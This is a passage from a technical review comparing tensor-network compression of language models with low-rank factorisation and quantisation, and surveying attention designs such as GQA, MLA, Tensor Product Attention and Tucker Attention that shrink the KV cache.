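Together, decomposition and the custom programs give a speedup of 1.25 times for one request and 1.29 times for fifty. With 1.54 times fewer parameters at the same precision, $\rho_{\text{gap}}$ is about 1.2, by far the best among these studies. The figures don't show how much of the speedup comes from the smaller weights and how much from the better programs.

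The rest of the advertised gain, from 50 to 75 tokens per second, comes from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Counting this gain as part of the compression would lower $\rho_{\text{gap}}$ to 0.8, as though the model's speedup exceeded its reduction in size. But speculative decoding also works with uncompressed models. Kozyrev and Maiboroda argue that compression frees the memory that the draft model needs, but the draft added only 2 GiB in their test, so the original model and a draft would have needed about 66 GiB, which fits on the same GPU. They did not test that combination, so we can't tell from comparing 75 with 40 tokens per second how much compression adds for someone who already uses speculative decoding.

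## Do tensor networks compress better than low-rank factorisation or quantisation?

In published comparisons at equal size, tensor networks usually do not compress better. A truncated SVD does as well or better, and rounding the weights to 4 bits beats both. Such comparisons were rare for a long time. Xu, Sharmin and Mandic (2024) complained that researchers studied matrix and tensor methods separately, which made their results hard to compare.

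### The competing methods

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The simplest version, round-to-nearest, places evenly spaced values across the range of the weights (16 values for 4 bits, 256 for 8 bits) and moves each weight to the nearest one. It needs no sample text or training. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a matrix about four times smaller.

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, which truncates the SVD of a few selected matrices without correcting the error. This works only for a few matrices. When plain SVD removes 20% of the weights throughout LLaMA-7B, perplexity on WikiText-2 rises from 5.68 to 20,061.

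Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-LLM*, brought that figure down to 7.94 by minimising the error in each layer's output instead of the error in its weights. Let the columns of $X$ be the layer's inputs on some sample text, and let $S$ be a square matrix with $SS^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. Then

$$\lVert (W - \widehat W)X \rVert_F = \lVert (W - \widehat W)S \rVert_F,$$

so the best $\widehat W$ of a given rank comes from truncating the SVD of $WS$ and multiplying the result by $S^{-1}$. Each dropped singular value now equals the output error it causes. The sample text came from WikiText-2, which flatters the result. On C4, a collection of web text, perplexity rose from 7.34 to 15.84.

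Later versions choose the ranks more carefully. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) gives each matrix its own compression rate. *Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) learns the truncation points by gradient descent, with only 224 trainable parameters for LLaMA-7B. *Dobi-SVD* also points out that replacing a square matrix with two SVD factors saves no space until half the singular values have been removed.

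The HASSLE-free method represents a matrix as $S + AB^{\top}$, where $S$ is here a sparse matrix that holds isolated important entries and $AB^{\top}$ has low rank. It also minimises the output error on sample text.

### The comparison on GPT-J and LLaMA-2

Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on a common scale in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*.

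1. Start in the middle of the model, where blocks tolerate damage best, and compress one more block at a time. In GPT-J 6B these are blocks 14 to 20, and in LLaMA-2 7B blocks 16 to 23.
2. Stack the attention weights of each block and apply a Tucker decomposition like TensorLLM's, with bonds of at most 64, 4 and 2.
3. Split the row and column numbers of each feed-forward matrix into 12 digits and approximate the matrix by an MPO of 12 tensors, with bonds of at most 64.
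4. In a second version of each run, repair the model by training a LoRA update of rank 16 for 100 steps on WikiText-2.
5. Measure perplexity on C4 and the share of the model's bits saved, leaving out the embeddings.

The table gives the results with five blocks compressed. Each perplexity pair is before and after the repair.

| Method | GPT-J, bits saved | GPT-J, perplexity | LLaMA-2 7B, bits saved | LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity |
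|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 11.71 | 0% | 6.63 |
| Tucker on attention | 5.7% | 14.92 → 14.20 | 5.1% | 8.64 → 8.25 |
| MPO on feed-forward layers | 11.5% | 21.46 → 18.36 | 10.2% | 10.99 → 9.73 |
| Tucker and MPO together | 17.2% | 28.26 → 19.00 | 15.3% | 12.34 → 11.09 |
| MPO on everything | 17.2% | 30.22 → 20.33 | 15.3% | 12.35 → 11.11 |

Compressing only the attention weights does the least damage but saves little. Zagitov and colleagues say it preserves perplexity. That is fair for one GPT-J block, where perplexity is 12.01 and 1.1% of the bits are saved, but overstated for seven blocks, where perplexity is 17.56 and 8% are saved.

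Replacing the MPOs with LASER helped a good deal. With Tucker on attention and a rank-1,024 SVD on the feed-forward layers, GPT-J reached a perplexity of about 19 while saving roughly 17% of bits, without the repair that the MPO mixture needed to do the same. Rounding the same blocks to 4 or 8 bits did better still, with no visible rise in perplexity, and 4-bit rounding saved up to about 18% of bits. HASSLE-free was the only decomposition that came close to rounding, and only at low compression.

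The ranking against rounding is clear, but the comparison between MPO and SVD was uneven. Five blocks make up about 17.2% of GPT-J's bits, so the tensor versions removed nearly all of the bits in those blocks. The Tucker bonds shrink a GPT-J attention layer 247 times, matching TensorLLM's record rate, and the MPOs shrink a LLaMA-2 feed-forward layer 399 times. Compression this heavy is close to deleting the blocks. A rank-1,024 SVD keeps about 31% of the weights in a GPT-J feed-forward layer, so it needs about six blocks to make the same saving. Part of its advantage may therefore come from damaging more blocks less severely. Deleting the same five blocks outright would be a useful control, because it would show whether the small tensors kept anything of value.

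Beatini, Maronese and Rodolà (2026), in *Activation-Aware Weight Tensorization*, compared the forms at milder compression rates. They replaced one matrix at a time in Llama 3.1 8B with an MPO or a tree tensor network, which joins its tensors in a tree instead of a chain. They also tried an activation-aware version, which scales the matrix before decomposing it. The original model's perplexity on WikiText was 8.64.

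| Method | 2 times smaller | 4 times smaller | 6 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO or tree | 8.79 | 8.90 | 8.97 |
| MPO or tree, activation-aware | 8.76 | 8.85 | 8.93 |
| Truncated SVD | 8.71 | 8.81 | 8.87 |

The differences are small because only one matrix changes at a time, but the SVD does better at every rate, even against the tensor networks that use information about the layer's inputs. This test gives better evidence than the GPT-J runs did that the MPO form itself has no advantage, because it doesn't involve near-deletion.

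### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts in a layer have the same shape and may do overlapping work, so they suit mode-specific tensorisation at least as well as attention heads do.

Zagitov and colleagues compared two methods for compressing the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. TD-MoE stacks the experts into a tensor and applies a Tucker decomposition. MoBE writes each expert's matrix as $A_e B_e$, where $A_e$ belongs to that expert and $B_e$ is a weighted sum of basis matrices that all the experts share. MoBE stayed close to the original model's perplexity at every compression rate they tried, while TD-MoE did much worse.

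One possible reason is that reducing the number of expert directions lowers accuracy more than higher feature ranks raise it. In an experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer, a Tucker form that kept all 32 expert directions and used feature ranks of 1,720 and 2,664 was more accurate than one of equal storage with 20 expert directions and feature ranks of 2,496 and 2,880.

Zagitov and colleagues count MoBE as a matrix method and take its success as evidence against tensor decomposition. But MoBE also contracts small tensors over shared indices, with the choice of basis matrix as one of the bonds. Its success shows that how the experts share weights matters a great deal, but is weaker evidence about whether a tensor network can describe the sharing.

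### Why rounding does so well

On random weights, 4-bit rounding loses much less than an SVD of the same size. Suppose the weights of a large square matrix are independent and normally distributed. Four bits allow sixteen values, which are 0.4 standard deviations apart if spread evenly over three standard deviations on either side of zero. The average squared rounding error is then $0.4^2/12 \approx 0.013$ of the variance, so rounding loses about 1.3% of the matrix's squared norm. An SVD of the same size can keep only one in eight singular values and loses about 62%.

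An MPO does no better on such a matrix. In the earlier example, an MPO with 44,000 numbers keeps about 6% of the squared norm of a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ random matrix, while an SVD of the same size keeps about 8%.

Trained matrices have more structure than this, but often not enough. *TwinQuant* (2026) reports that the singular values of language-model weights decay slowly, so that many directions carry a noticeable share of the total. Rounding doesn't depend on this decay, because it keeps every direction and adds a little noise to each, while a low-rank or tensor form removes some directions completely.

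### The theoretical explanation

Zagitov and colleagues give a more specific reason why tensor forms should do worse than the SVD. Their argument depends on the difference between the Frobenius norm of the error matrix $E = W - \widehat W$ and its operator norm, $\lVert E \rVert_2$. The operator norm is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch any input vector, so it measures the worst case.

1. Truncating the SVD to rank $k$ gives the smallest possible error in both norms. The operator-norm error is the first dropped singular value, $\sigma_{k+1}$.
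2. The usual algorithms for Tucker and MPO forms come with a guarantee only for the Frobenius norm.
3. The operator norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm. For a tensor with $d$ modes, flattened into a matrix along one of them, this gives
$$\frac{\lVert W - \widehat W \rVert_2}{\sigma_{k+1}} \;\le\; \sqrt d\,\sqrt{1 + \sum_{i > k+1} \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{k+1}}\right)^2}.$$
4. If the singular values fall off as $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below one half, the right-hand side grows with the width of the layer, roughly as $N^{1/2-\alpha}$ for $N$ singular values.
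5. In the expert tensors of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fitted values of $\alpha$ range from 0.025 to 0.40, all below one half.
6. Operator-norm errors govern how a disturbance passes through the residual stream, so they build up over the layers and ruin the output.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct and useful. Step 3 gives only an upper bound on the error, and the bound is very loose when the singular values decay slowly. For example, with 1,000 singular values, $\alpha = 0.05$, 500 values kept and a three-mode tensor, the formula allows an error of 38 times $\sigma_{501}$. But the standard Tucker algorithm multiplies the flattened matrix by a projection on each side. Because projections never lengthen a vector, one can show that the error is at most $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_{501}^2}$. In this example $\sigma_1$ is only 1.36 times $\sigma_{501}$, so the error is at most 1.7 times $\sigma_{501}$.

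A flat spectrum does make compression hard, even for the SVD, because the discarded singular values hold much of the squared norm. In the same example, keeping half of the singular values keeps only 54% of the squared norm.

They also claim that a matrix's tensor norm, its largest overlap with a product of unit vectors, never exceeds its operator norm. This is false when row and column digits are paired, as they are in their own MPOs. For example, an $8 \times 8$ identity matrix split into three pairs of two-valued digits is a product of three $2 \times 2$ identities. Its operator norm is 1, but its tensor norm is $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$.

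The evidence for the remaining steps is also thin. The exponents come from the stacked experts of one model, not from attention weights, and Zagitov and colleagues acknowledge that they may not carry over to other layers. To study the build-up over layers, they measured the angle between the residual-stream vectors of the original and compressed models. Models with high perplexity generally had larger angles. However, when the LoRA repair lowered the perplexity of the all-MPO GPT-J from 30.22 to 20.33, the angle rose from 28.2 to 31.2 degrees, so a model can evidently recover much of its quality without returning to its original vectors.

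### Single weights that matter

Removing a single weight can raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Researchers call the few weights with this effect super-weights. LLaMA-2 7B has one in an early feed-forward matrix of size $4{,}096 \times 11{,}008$. It contributes almost nothing to the matrix's Frobenius norm, so a truncated SVD won't necessarily preserve it.

Zagitov and colleagues truncated the SVD of this matrix at increasing ranks and checked when the super-weight returned to its original value, which took a rank of at least 1,500. They repeated the test for the entries that HASSLE-free had picked out as important for the layer's output, and recovering all of those took nearly the full rank of 4,096. The results were similar for a feed-forward matrix without a super-weight.

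The super-weight alone is a small problem, because a program can store one number separately. A rank of 1,500 would still halve the storage of this matrix. The larger set of entries is more worrying, so Zagitov and colleagues stored up to one entry in a million exactly (about 45 entries for a matrix of this size) and used an MPO for the rest. This helped GPT-J substantially when many blocks were compressed but made almost no difference to LLaMA-2 7B.

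These experiments show that plain truncation misses important details in feed-forward layers, at least as much with the SVD as with tensor networks. But useful compression may not need nearly full rank, because a layer can give nearly the right output on real text even if many of its individual weights are wrong. This is why SVD-LLM improves so much on plain SVD at the same rank.

### Measuring the error on real inputs

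If the Frobenius norm of the weights is the wrong target, one remedy is to change the target and keep the tensor network. Two studies suggest that reweighting the Frobenius loss can mitigate the failures, contrary to what Zagitov and colleagues write.

Beatini and colleagues multiply each column of a weight matrix by the typical size of the input it receives, decompose the result, and divide the input by the same factors when the model runs. Columns with large inputs then count for more in the fit. The decomposition algorithm stays the same, and running the model takes one extra multiplication per input coordinate. Across three models, the scaling removed 12% to 35% of the perplexity increase from compressing a single matrix. When they compressed the attention weights in the last eight blocks of Llama 3.1 8B to half their size, perplexity was 10.45 with the scaling and 11.85 without it.

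They also checked which kind of error predicts damage to the model. For query and key matrices, the rank correlation between output error and perplexity was 0.40 to 0.79, depending on the model. For weight error, it was between −0.21 and −0.30, so a closer fit to the weights did not tend to go with a better model. This supports the general diagnosis of Zagitov and colleagues but contradicts their view that reweighting is useless.

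In the same experiments, some attention weights were easier to compress than others. In Ministral 8B, a tree network of half the original size gave a relative output error of 0.19 for queries and keys, but 0.56 for values and 0.49 for the output matrix. Errors for the feed-forward matrices ranged from 0.35 to 0.66, so the value and output matrices were about as hard to compress.

Koike-Akino, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LatentLLM*, go further and compress queries and keys together. Three of them later worked on EinSort. They minimise the squared error in the attention scores before the softmax, summed over heads. To do this, they weight each head's QK matrix by the inputs on both sides,

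$$G_h = C^{1/2}\, W_{Q,h}^{\top} W_{K,h}\, C^{1/2}, \qquad C = XX^{\top},$$

stack the $G_h$ into a tensor, and apply a Tucker decomposition that leaves the head mode alone. All heads share one factor for queries and one for keys, and each head has its own slice of the core. Because a QK matrix doesn't depend on the gauge, this avoids a weakness of TensorLLM, which compares coordinates that different heads don't align.

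LatentLLM also uses gauge freedom. In a factorisation $BA$ of rank $r$, the gauge can be chosen so that $r$ columns of $A$ form an identity matrix, which saves storing $r^2$ numbers. This removes the limitation that Dobi-SVD described. When making a square matrix 20% smaller, this factorisation can keep 55% of the singular values, compared with 40% for an ordinary one.

The next table gives C4 perplexities for OPT-6.7B, an older model, with all its linear layers compressed and no healing. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 12.7, and plain SVD raises it to more than 20,000 at every compression rate shown.

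| Weights removed | SVD weighted by inputs | LatentLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| 20% | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 24.0 | 18.4 |

These are good results for a method that uses no training, and they show that a tensor decomposition can be part of a competitive compressor. The Tucker step's contribution is unclear from these results, because LatentLLM also differs from the weighted SVD in its choice of gauge and its treatment of the feed-forward layers. Compressing the value and output matrices jointly was no better than compressing them separately. The sample text also came from C4, although the methods ranked in the same order on two other collections.

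Rotary position encoding complicates the method because it gives each distance between tokens its own QK matrix. Koike-Akino and colleagues fitted the matrices for a window of ten tokens together. This lowered the error by only 1 to 2 decibels compared with ignoring the rotation, so ignoring it may be good enough at short distances.

In another of their experiments, a sparse approximation alone did better than a sparse matrix plus a low-rank one. HASSLE-free may therefore perform well mostly because of its sparse part. But a sparse matrix also requires storing the positions of its nonzero entries, which can use up much of the storage saved.

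### What healing can change

The Zagitov study deliberately kept healing light, at 100 steps, so its results set a lower limit on what training can recover. Healing still undid 56% of the perplexity increase for GPT-J with Tucker and MPO together, and 22% for LLaMA-2 7B. Kozyrev and Maiboroda healed their models for much longer, as did the CompactifAI group. Tarasov and colleagues conclude from the Zagitov results that healing has to be a full training stage.

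The study therefore doesn't rule out that a well-healed tensor network could work. But every method can use healing, so a fair test would give an SVD of the same size the same training, with the same source of training signal. *Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026) recommends that a model compressed and then quantised to 4 bits should learn from the outputs of the original model rather than those of the compressed model before quantisation, which has already lost some of its ability.

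### Combining decomposition with quantisation

The strongest argument for decomposition is that it can add to the savings from quantisation. Below 4 bits, rounding errors grow quickly. *Compression Trinity* (2026) argues that this limits how much quantisation alone can save, and that other methods should supplement it. If the savings multiplied without extra loss, a model with a third fewer weights, each stored at 4 bits, would be a sixth the size of the 16-bit original.

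There is some evidence that the losses from quantisation and low-rank factorisation don't compound badly at moderate rates. In *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026), Qwen2-7B performed about as well when it was quantised to 8 bits before a 20% low-rank reduction as it did with the reduction alone. Combining the two is harder at 4 bits. *TwinQuant* found that simply rounding the factors of an SVD to 4 bits can cause large errors, because their entries differ widely in scale. It proposes learning factors that are easier to round.

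A combined method also has to outperform quantisation alone at the same final size. Dobi-SVD with 4-bit quantisation shrinks LLaMA-7B to 3.4 GB but raises its WikiText-2 perplexity from 5.68 to 9.97. 4-bit quantisation alone shrinks a model of this size to about 3.4 GB too, with only small losses in the CompactifAI tests, so the SVD seems to make the model worse without making it smaller.

Low-rank factors can instead correct the rounding error. *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA* (2026) analyses the approximation $W \approx Q + LR$, where $Q$ is a full-size quantised matrix and $LR$ is a low-rank correction. The correction only has to capture part of a small error, so the weights don't need to have low rank. An MPO could in principle replace $LR$, but the SVD's results at equal size give little reason to expect a gain.

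Decomposition could help more at sizes below what 4-bit quantisation reaches. CompactifAI's smallest model takes up 2.1 GB, or about 2.5 bits for each weight of the original. It should be compared with an ordinary model quantised to 2 or 3 bits and healed on the same data.

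## Does it help to train attention in tensor form from the start?

Training attention in a restricted form can shrink the KV cache by a factor of ten or more with little or no loss of quality. The restricted forms in wide use are simple, and their tensor analysis came later. More elaborate forms have so far done about as well in small models, but not clearly better.

### Learning within a structure

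Compression after training has to approximate one particular set of weights, which usually needs large bonds because ordinary training doesn't reward small ones. A model trained in a restricted form only has to find some weights of that form that predict text well, and its other layers can adapt to the restriction. For example, if a designer imposes digits on the residual stream, the model can learn to arrange its coordinates to suit them, whereas the arrangement is arbitrary in a model trained without them.

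Sharing heads can work much better when a model is trained that way from the start. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (Krishnan and Schulz, 2026) approximated the keys that LLaMA-2-13B stores while reading a text. Forcing the keys of all 40 heads in each layer to be mixtures of only 20 gave a relative error of 59%. Yet many models are trained with several query heads sharing each key head, a tighter restriction, and they work well. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 2.9 billion parameters from scratch and found that sharing keys and values in this way raised perplexity by only 2% at equal total size.

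### Shared heads and latent vectors as factorisations

Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Tucker Attention*, stack the QK matrices of a layer's heads into one tensor with modes for the head, the query side and the key side. In ordinary attention it has the form

$$\mathcal{W}_{hab} = \sum_{n,m} C_{hnm}\,(W_Q)_{na}\,(W_K)_{mb},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ contain the rows of all heads. This is a Tucker decomposition with nothing to learn in its core: $C_{hnm}$ is 1 if $n = m$ and that coordinate belongs to head $h$, and 0 otherwise. The OV matrices form a second tensor of the same kind.

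For each earlier token, the KV cache holds the numbers that cross the key bond of the first tensor and the value bond of the second. Narrowing these bonds therefore shrinks the cache. In a full-attention layer with stream vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads of size 128, each bond has dimension $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$, so the cache holds 8,192 numbers per token.

In multi-query attention (MQA), all 32 query heads share one key head and one value head. This reduces the dimension of both bonds to 128 and the cache to 256 numbers. Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a compromise in which each group of query heads shares one key-value head. With eight key-value heads, as in Llama-3-8B, the bonds have dimension 1,024 and the cache holds 2,048 numbers.

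Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, narrows the bonds without making heads share keys. It compresses each stream vector to a latent vector $c_j = W_D x_j$, from which every head computes its own key $W_{UK,h}\, c_j$ and value $W_{UV,h}\, c_j$. In DeepSeek's configuration, the latent vector is four times the size of a head, or 512 numbers here. The cache needs only one copy, because keys and values come from the same vector. The model doesn't have to rebuild the keys either, since

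$$q_{i,h} \cdot (W_{UK,h}\, c_j) = (W_{UK,h}^{\top} q_{i,h}) \cdot c_j,$$

and it can compute the vector in brackets once for each new token.

Rotary encoding breaks this shortcut because it puts the rotation $R_{j-i}$ between the query and $W_{UK,h}$, so the vector in brackets would differ for every earlier token. DeepSeek therefore leaves these keys unrotated and adds a small rotated key, half the size of a head, that all heads share. The score is the sum of the two dot products, and the cache grows to $512 + 64 = 576$ numbers.

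### Tensor Product Attention

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need*, factorise the keys and values themselves instead of the weights. The keys of one token form a matrix $K_j$ with one row per head. Tensor Product Attention (TPA) builds it as a sum of $R_K$ outer products:

$$K_j = \frac{1}{R_K} \sum_{r=1}^{R_K} a_r(x_j)\, b_r(x_j)^{\top}, \qquad a_r(x_j) = W^a_r x_j, \quad b_r(x_j) = W^b_r x_j.$$

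Here $a_r$ has one number per head, and $b_r$ has the same dimension as a head. Each head's key is therefore a weighted sum of the same $R_K$ vectors, with weights that depend on the token. Queries and values have the same form, with their own ranks $R_Q$ and $R_V$.

If the vectors $a_r$ are constants, TPA reduces to older designs. A single vector of ones gives MQA, vectors that mark the members of each group give GQA, and one vector per head gives full attention. In TPA itself, however, both factors depend on the stream vector $x_j$, so the keys are quadratic in $x_j$. A TPA head therefore has no fixed QK matrix, and TPA is not simply a narrower version of the tensor $\mathcal{W}$.

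Rotary encoding causes no difficulty. The rotation acts on the coordinates within a head and $a_r$ acts on the head index, so it is enough to rotate $b_r$. The score of head $h$, before the usual scaling, is

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{1}{R_Q R_K} \sum_{r,s} a^Q_{r,h}(x_i)\, a^K_{s,h}(x_j)\;\, b^Q_r(x_i)^{\top} R_{j-i}\, b^K_s(x_j).$$

The cache stores the factors, with the key vectors $b^K_s$ already rotated. In the example, it takes $(R_K + R_V)(32 + 128)$ numbers per token, or 640 when both ranks are 2. The last column below assumes a text of 100,000 tokens, 32 layers and 16-bit numbers.

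| Design | Numbers per token and layer | Cache for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 8,192 | 52 GB |
| GQA, eight key-value heads | 2,048 | 13 GB |
| TPA, rank 2 | 640 | 4.1 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 3.7 GB |
| MQA | 256 | 1.6 GB |

Zhang and colleagues say that TPA needs a smaller cache than several other designs, including MQA and MLA, but with the same number of heads, TPA's cache can't be smaller than MQA's. Even at rank 1, TPA stores 320 numbers.

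### Quality at matched size

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. At 353 million parameters, TPA averaged 51.4% on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.1% to 50.4% for full attention, MQA, GQA and MLA. At 773 million, a TPA variant that leaves the queries unfactorised had the best average, 53.5%, compared with 53.3% for MLA and 53.1% for full TPA. That variant had scored slightly below full attention at 353 million, so differences of about a point may be noise.

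The quality tests used a different number of heads for each design to match parameter counts. In the 32-head example, a TPA layer with query rank 6 would need about 109 heads to have as many parameters as full attention, and its cache would then hold about 950 numbers instead of 640. The speed tests used key and value ranks of 1, which are lower than those used to get the quality results. At these ranks, TPA often generated text faster than the other designs, especially with long texts.

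Liu and colleagues ran an independent test on models with 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 98 billion tokens. They adjusted the feed-forward layers so that all the models were the same total size. The perplexities are averages over seven text collections, and the accuracies over seven common-sense tests.

| Design | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MQA | 14.31 | 57.6 |
| GQA | 14.14 | 57.9 |
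| TPA | 13.99 | 57.9 |
| Full attention | 13.86 | 57.8 |
| MLA | 13.73 | 58.8 |
| MLA split into four latent vectors | 13.67 | 58.8 |

TPA is better than GQA here but no longer better than full attention or MLA. Liu and colleagues initialized every model's output weights to zero, as TPA does, and rescaled MLA's latent vectors. Both changes improved training, which may explain why MLA did better than in the original comparison. The last row shows their own design, which runs attention separately on each quarter of the latent vector and adds the results.

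However, rankings from single training runs are unreliable. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) gives all heads a shared key matrix and adds a low-rank correction for each head. At 6.3 billion parameters, this design had a loss of 2.288, compared with 2.319 for full attention and 2.377 for MLA, which came last. But the new design's cache is 45% of the full size, while MLA's is 12.5%. MQA also had a lower loss than GQA with two key-value heads (2.304 compared with 2.354), although GQA could copy MQA exactly by making its two heads identical. Chance or tuning must explain that gap, which is larger than the new design's lead over full attention.

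*Kronecker Product Attention* (2026) replaces TPA's outer products with Kronecker products of two small matrices. It reports an average of 52.9% across nine tests at 353 million parameters, 1.5 points above TPA with the same cache compression. Its figures for the competing designs are those of Zhang and colleagues, not new runs. Nearly all of the gain comes from two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ. On the other seven, it averages 46.5% and TPA averages 46.3%. A difference in training or scoring between the two teams could produce the same pattern.

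### Tucker Attention

Klein and colleagues make the Tucker form itself trainable:

$$\mathcal{W}_{hab} = \sum_{p=1}^{r_1}\sum_{q=1}^{r_2}\sum_{s=1}^{r_3} C_{pqs}\; U^{(1)}_{hp}\, U^{(2)}_{aq}\, U^{(3)}_{bs}.$$

The OV tensor has the same form, with its own core and factors. Unlike the designs above, Tucker Attention can also narrow the bond on the head mode so that, for example, 12 heads are mixtures of 8 patterns. It can shrink the output side, which MLA leaves at full size.

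1. Each token $j$ gets one key vector $k_j = U^{(3)\top} x_j$ with $r_3$ numbers, which all heads share.
2. Token $i$ gets a different query for each head, $\hat q_{i,h,s} = \sum_{p,q,a} C_{pqs}\, U^{(1)}_{hp}\, U^{(2)}_{aq}\, x_{ia}$, also with $r_3$ numbers.
3. The score is $\hat q_{i,h} \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, and the softmax follows as usual.
4. Values work like keys, with one shared vector per token that the second core and the output factor expand for each head.

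The cache holds $2r_3$ numbers per token, or $r_3$ if keys and values share a factor. Because all heads use the same keys and values, existing fast programs for MQA can run the attention step.

There is no separate head coordinate to rotate, so Klein and colleagues rotate the shared key vector instead and use the score $\hat q_{i,h}^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j$. The rotation still depends only on the distance between tokens, and the program can rotate each key once before caching it. The rotation speeds differ from those in ordinary rotary encoding because they are spread over $r_3$ coordinates instead of $d_h$. This method also removes the need for MLA's extra rotary key. In a small test on Shakespeare's text, MLA trained successfully this way.

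In GPT-2 small with learned position vectors, Tucker Attention with bonds of 8, 128 and 128 used 3.6 times fewer attention parameters than full attention and had nearly the same loss (2.868 against 2.861). With rotary encoding, the gap in loss was wider (2.881 against 2.831). The next table gives results for a Llama-style model of about a billion parameters, with one training run per row.

| Design | Attention weights | Cache | Perplexity |
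|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 268 MB | 268 MB | 12.87 |
| GQA, eight key-value heads | 168 MB | 67 MB | 13.62 |
| GQA, two key-value heads | 142 MB | 16.7 MB | 13.87 |
| MLA, latent size 128 | 93 MB | 16.7 MB | 14.54 |
| Tucker, bonds 32, 128, 128 | 33.5 MB | 16.7 MB | 14.29 |
| Tucker, bonds 32, 64, 64 | 12.6 MB | 8.4 MB | 14.76 |

Tucker Attention beats MLA here, with fewer weights and lower perplexity at the same cache size. GQA has even lower perplexity at that cache size, but needs four times as many attention weights. Klein and colleagues report that Tucker Attention's loss is 1–3% higher than that of the standard eight-head GQA, which amounts to 5–8% higher perplexity.

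The models in the table differ in size because only attention changed. Going from eight-head GQA to the larger Tucker version removes about 67 million parameters, or 7% of the model. A GQA model with slightly smaller feed-forward layers would save as many, and its perplexity would show whether attention is the right place to cut. These runs also kept all 32 directions on the head mode, so the largest test did not compress across heads.

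### Fitting tensors to the cache of a trained model

Tensor formats can also compress a trained model's cache while the model runs. Krishnan and Schulz treated each layer's keys as a tensor with modes for head, token and feature (the coordinate within a head), and its values as another. They fitted Tucker, CP, tensor-train and t-SVD formats to the caches of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B for texts of 1,024 tokens. The t-SVD takes a Fourier transform along one mode and truncates an SVD at each frequency. CP needed too much memory to run on the larger model. The table gives relative errors for Mistral-7B.

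| Format | Keys, 2 times smaller | Values, 2 times smaller | Keys, 5 times smaller | Values, 5 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | 0.087 | 0.279 | 0.176 | 0.503 |
| CP | 0.098 | 0.301 | 0.224 | 0.574 |
| t-SVD | 0.147 | 0.427 | 0.268 | 0.655 |
| Tensor train | 0.224 | 0.552 | 0.387 | 0.779 |

Krishnan and Schulz attribute Tucker's success to how it handles the head mode. Mistral's eight key-value heads all contribute similar amounts to the norm, and dropping even one direction among them causes at least 28% error. Tucker can keep this mode whole and compress other modes instead. When the fitting program could shorten any mode, it kept all 8 heads and all 128 features and shortened only the token mode.

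But a Tucker form that truncates only one mode is an ordinary matrix factorisation, here the truncated SVD of a $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix with a row for each token and a column for each pair of head and feature. The tensor train did badly largely because Krishnan and Schulz put the token mode in the middle of the chain. With tokens at one end and heads in the middle, a chain half the original size could keep 248 token directions, almost as many as the 256 that Tucker keeps. The result is therefore better evidence about which mode to shorten than about which format to use.

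They also compared Tucker with two matrix methods that combine several heads or layers. Tucker had higher errors for keys but lower errors for values. In this test, keys and values shared one storage limit, and Tucker's fitting program could move storage between them. At twofold compression, Tucker's key error was 0.147, up from 0.087 with separate limits, while its value error fell from 0.279 to 0.179. Some of the difference between keys and values may therefore come from how the program divided the storage.

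Rotary encoding makes keys harder to compress. Errors were 41% to 64% higher when the fit used rotated keys, so it is better to compress the keys first and rotate them when reading the cache.

All of these are reconstruction errors, and Krishnan and Schulz did not measure perplexity, task accuracy or speed. An error in the keys matters only if it changes the attention pattern. In a head without rotary encoding, adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, so the softmax gives the same pattern however large the reconstruction error is. A small error in a direction where the queries have large components could do more harm. It is also unclear how the method would work during generation, when each new token adds a row that the stored token factor doesn't yet cover.

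### Earlier models with tensor-form weights

Researchers have tried to train transformers in tensor form since at least 2019, when Ma and colleagues built attention from a block-term decomposition, a sum of several small Tucker terms. Each term had its own core, but all the terms shared the queries, keys and values as factor matrices. Ordinary attention has a related structure, since the stacked tensor $\mathcal{W}$ is a sum of low-rank blocks, one per head.

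*Efficient GPT Model Pre-training using Tensor Train Matrix Representation* (2023) trained GPT-2 small with MPOs in place of its fully connected layers. On WikiText-103, removing over 30% of the parameters worsened perplexity by about half a percent, and removing over 40% worsened it by 3%. These results are relative to the full-size GPT-2, so they don't show whether a narrower ordinary model would have done as well, a question the PicoGPT experiments in 2026 also left open. Training also went through the same text 40 times, and with that much repetition, having fewer parameters may do little harm.

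### What deployed models use

GQA and MLA are the designs in wide use. According to Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B uses GQA with 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 use MLA. O'Neill and colleagues describe MQA and GQA as standard in large models such as PaLM and LLaMA. None of these studies mentions a deployed model that uses TPA, Tucker Attention or MPO weights.

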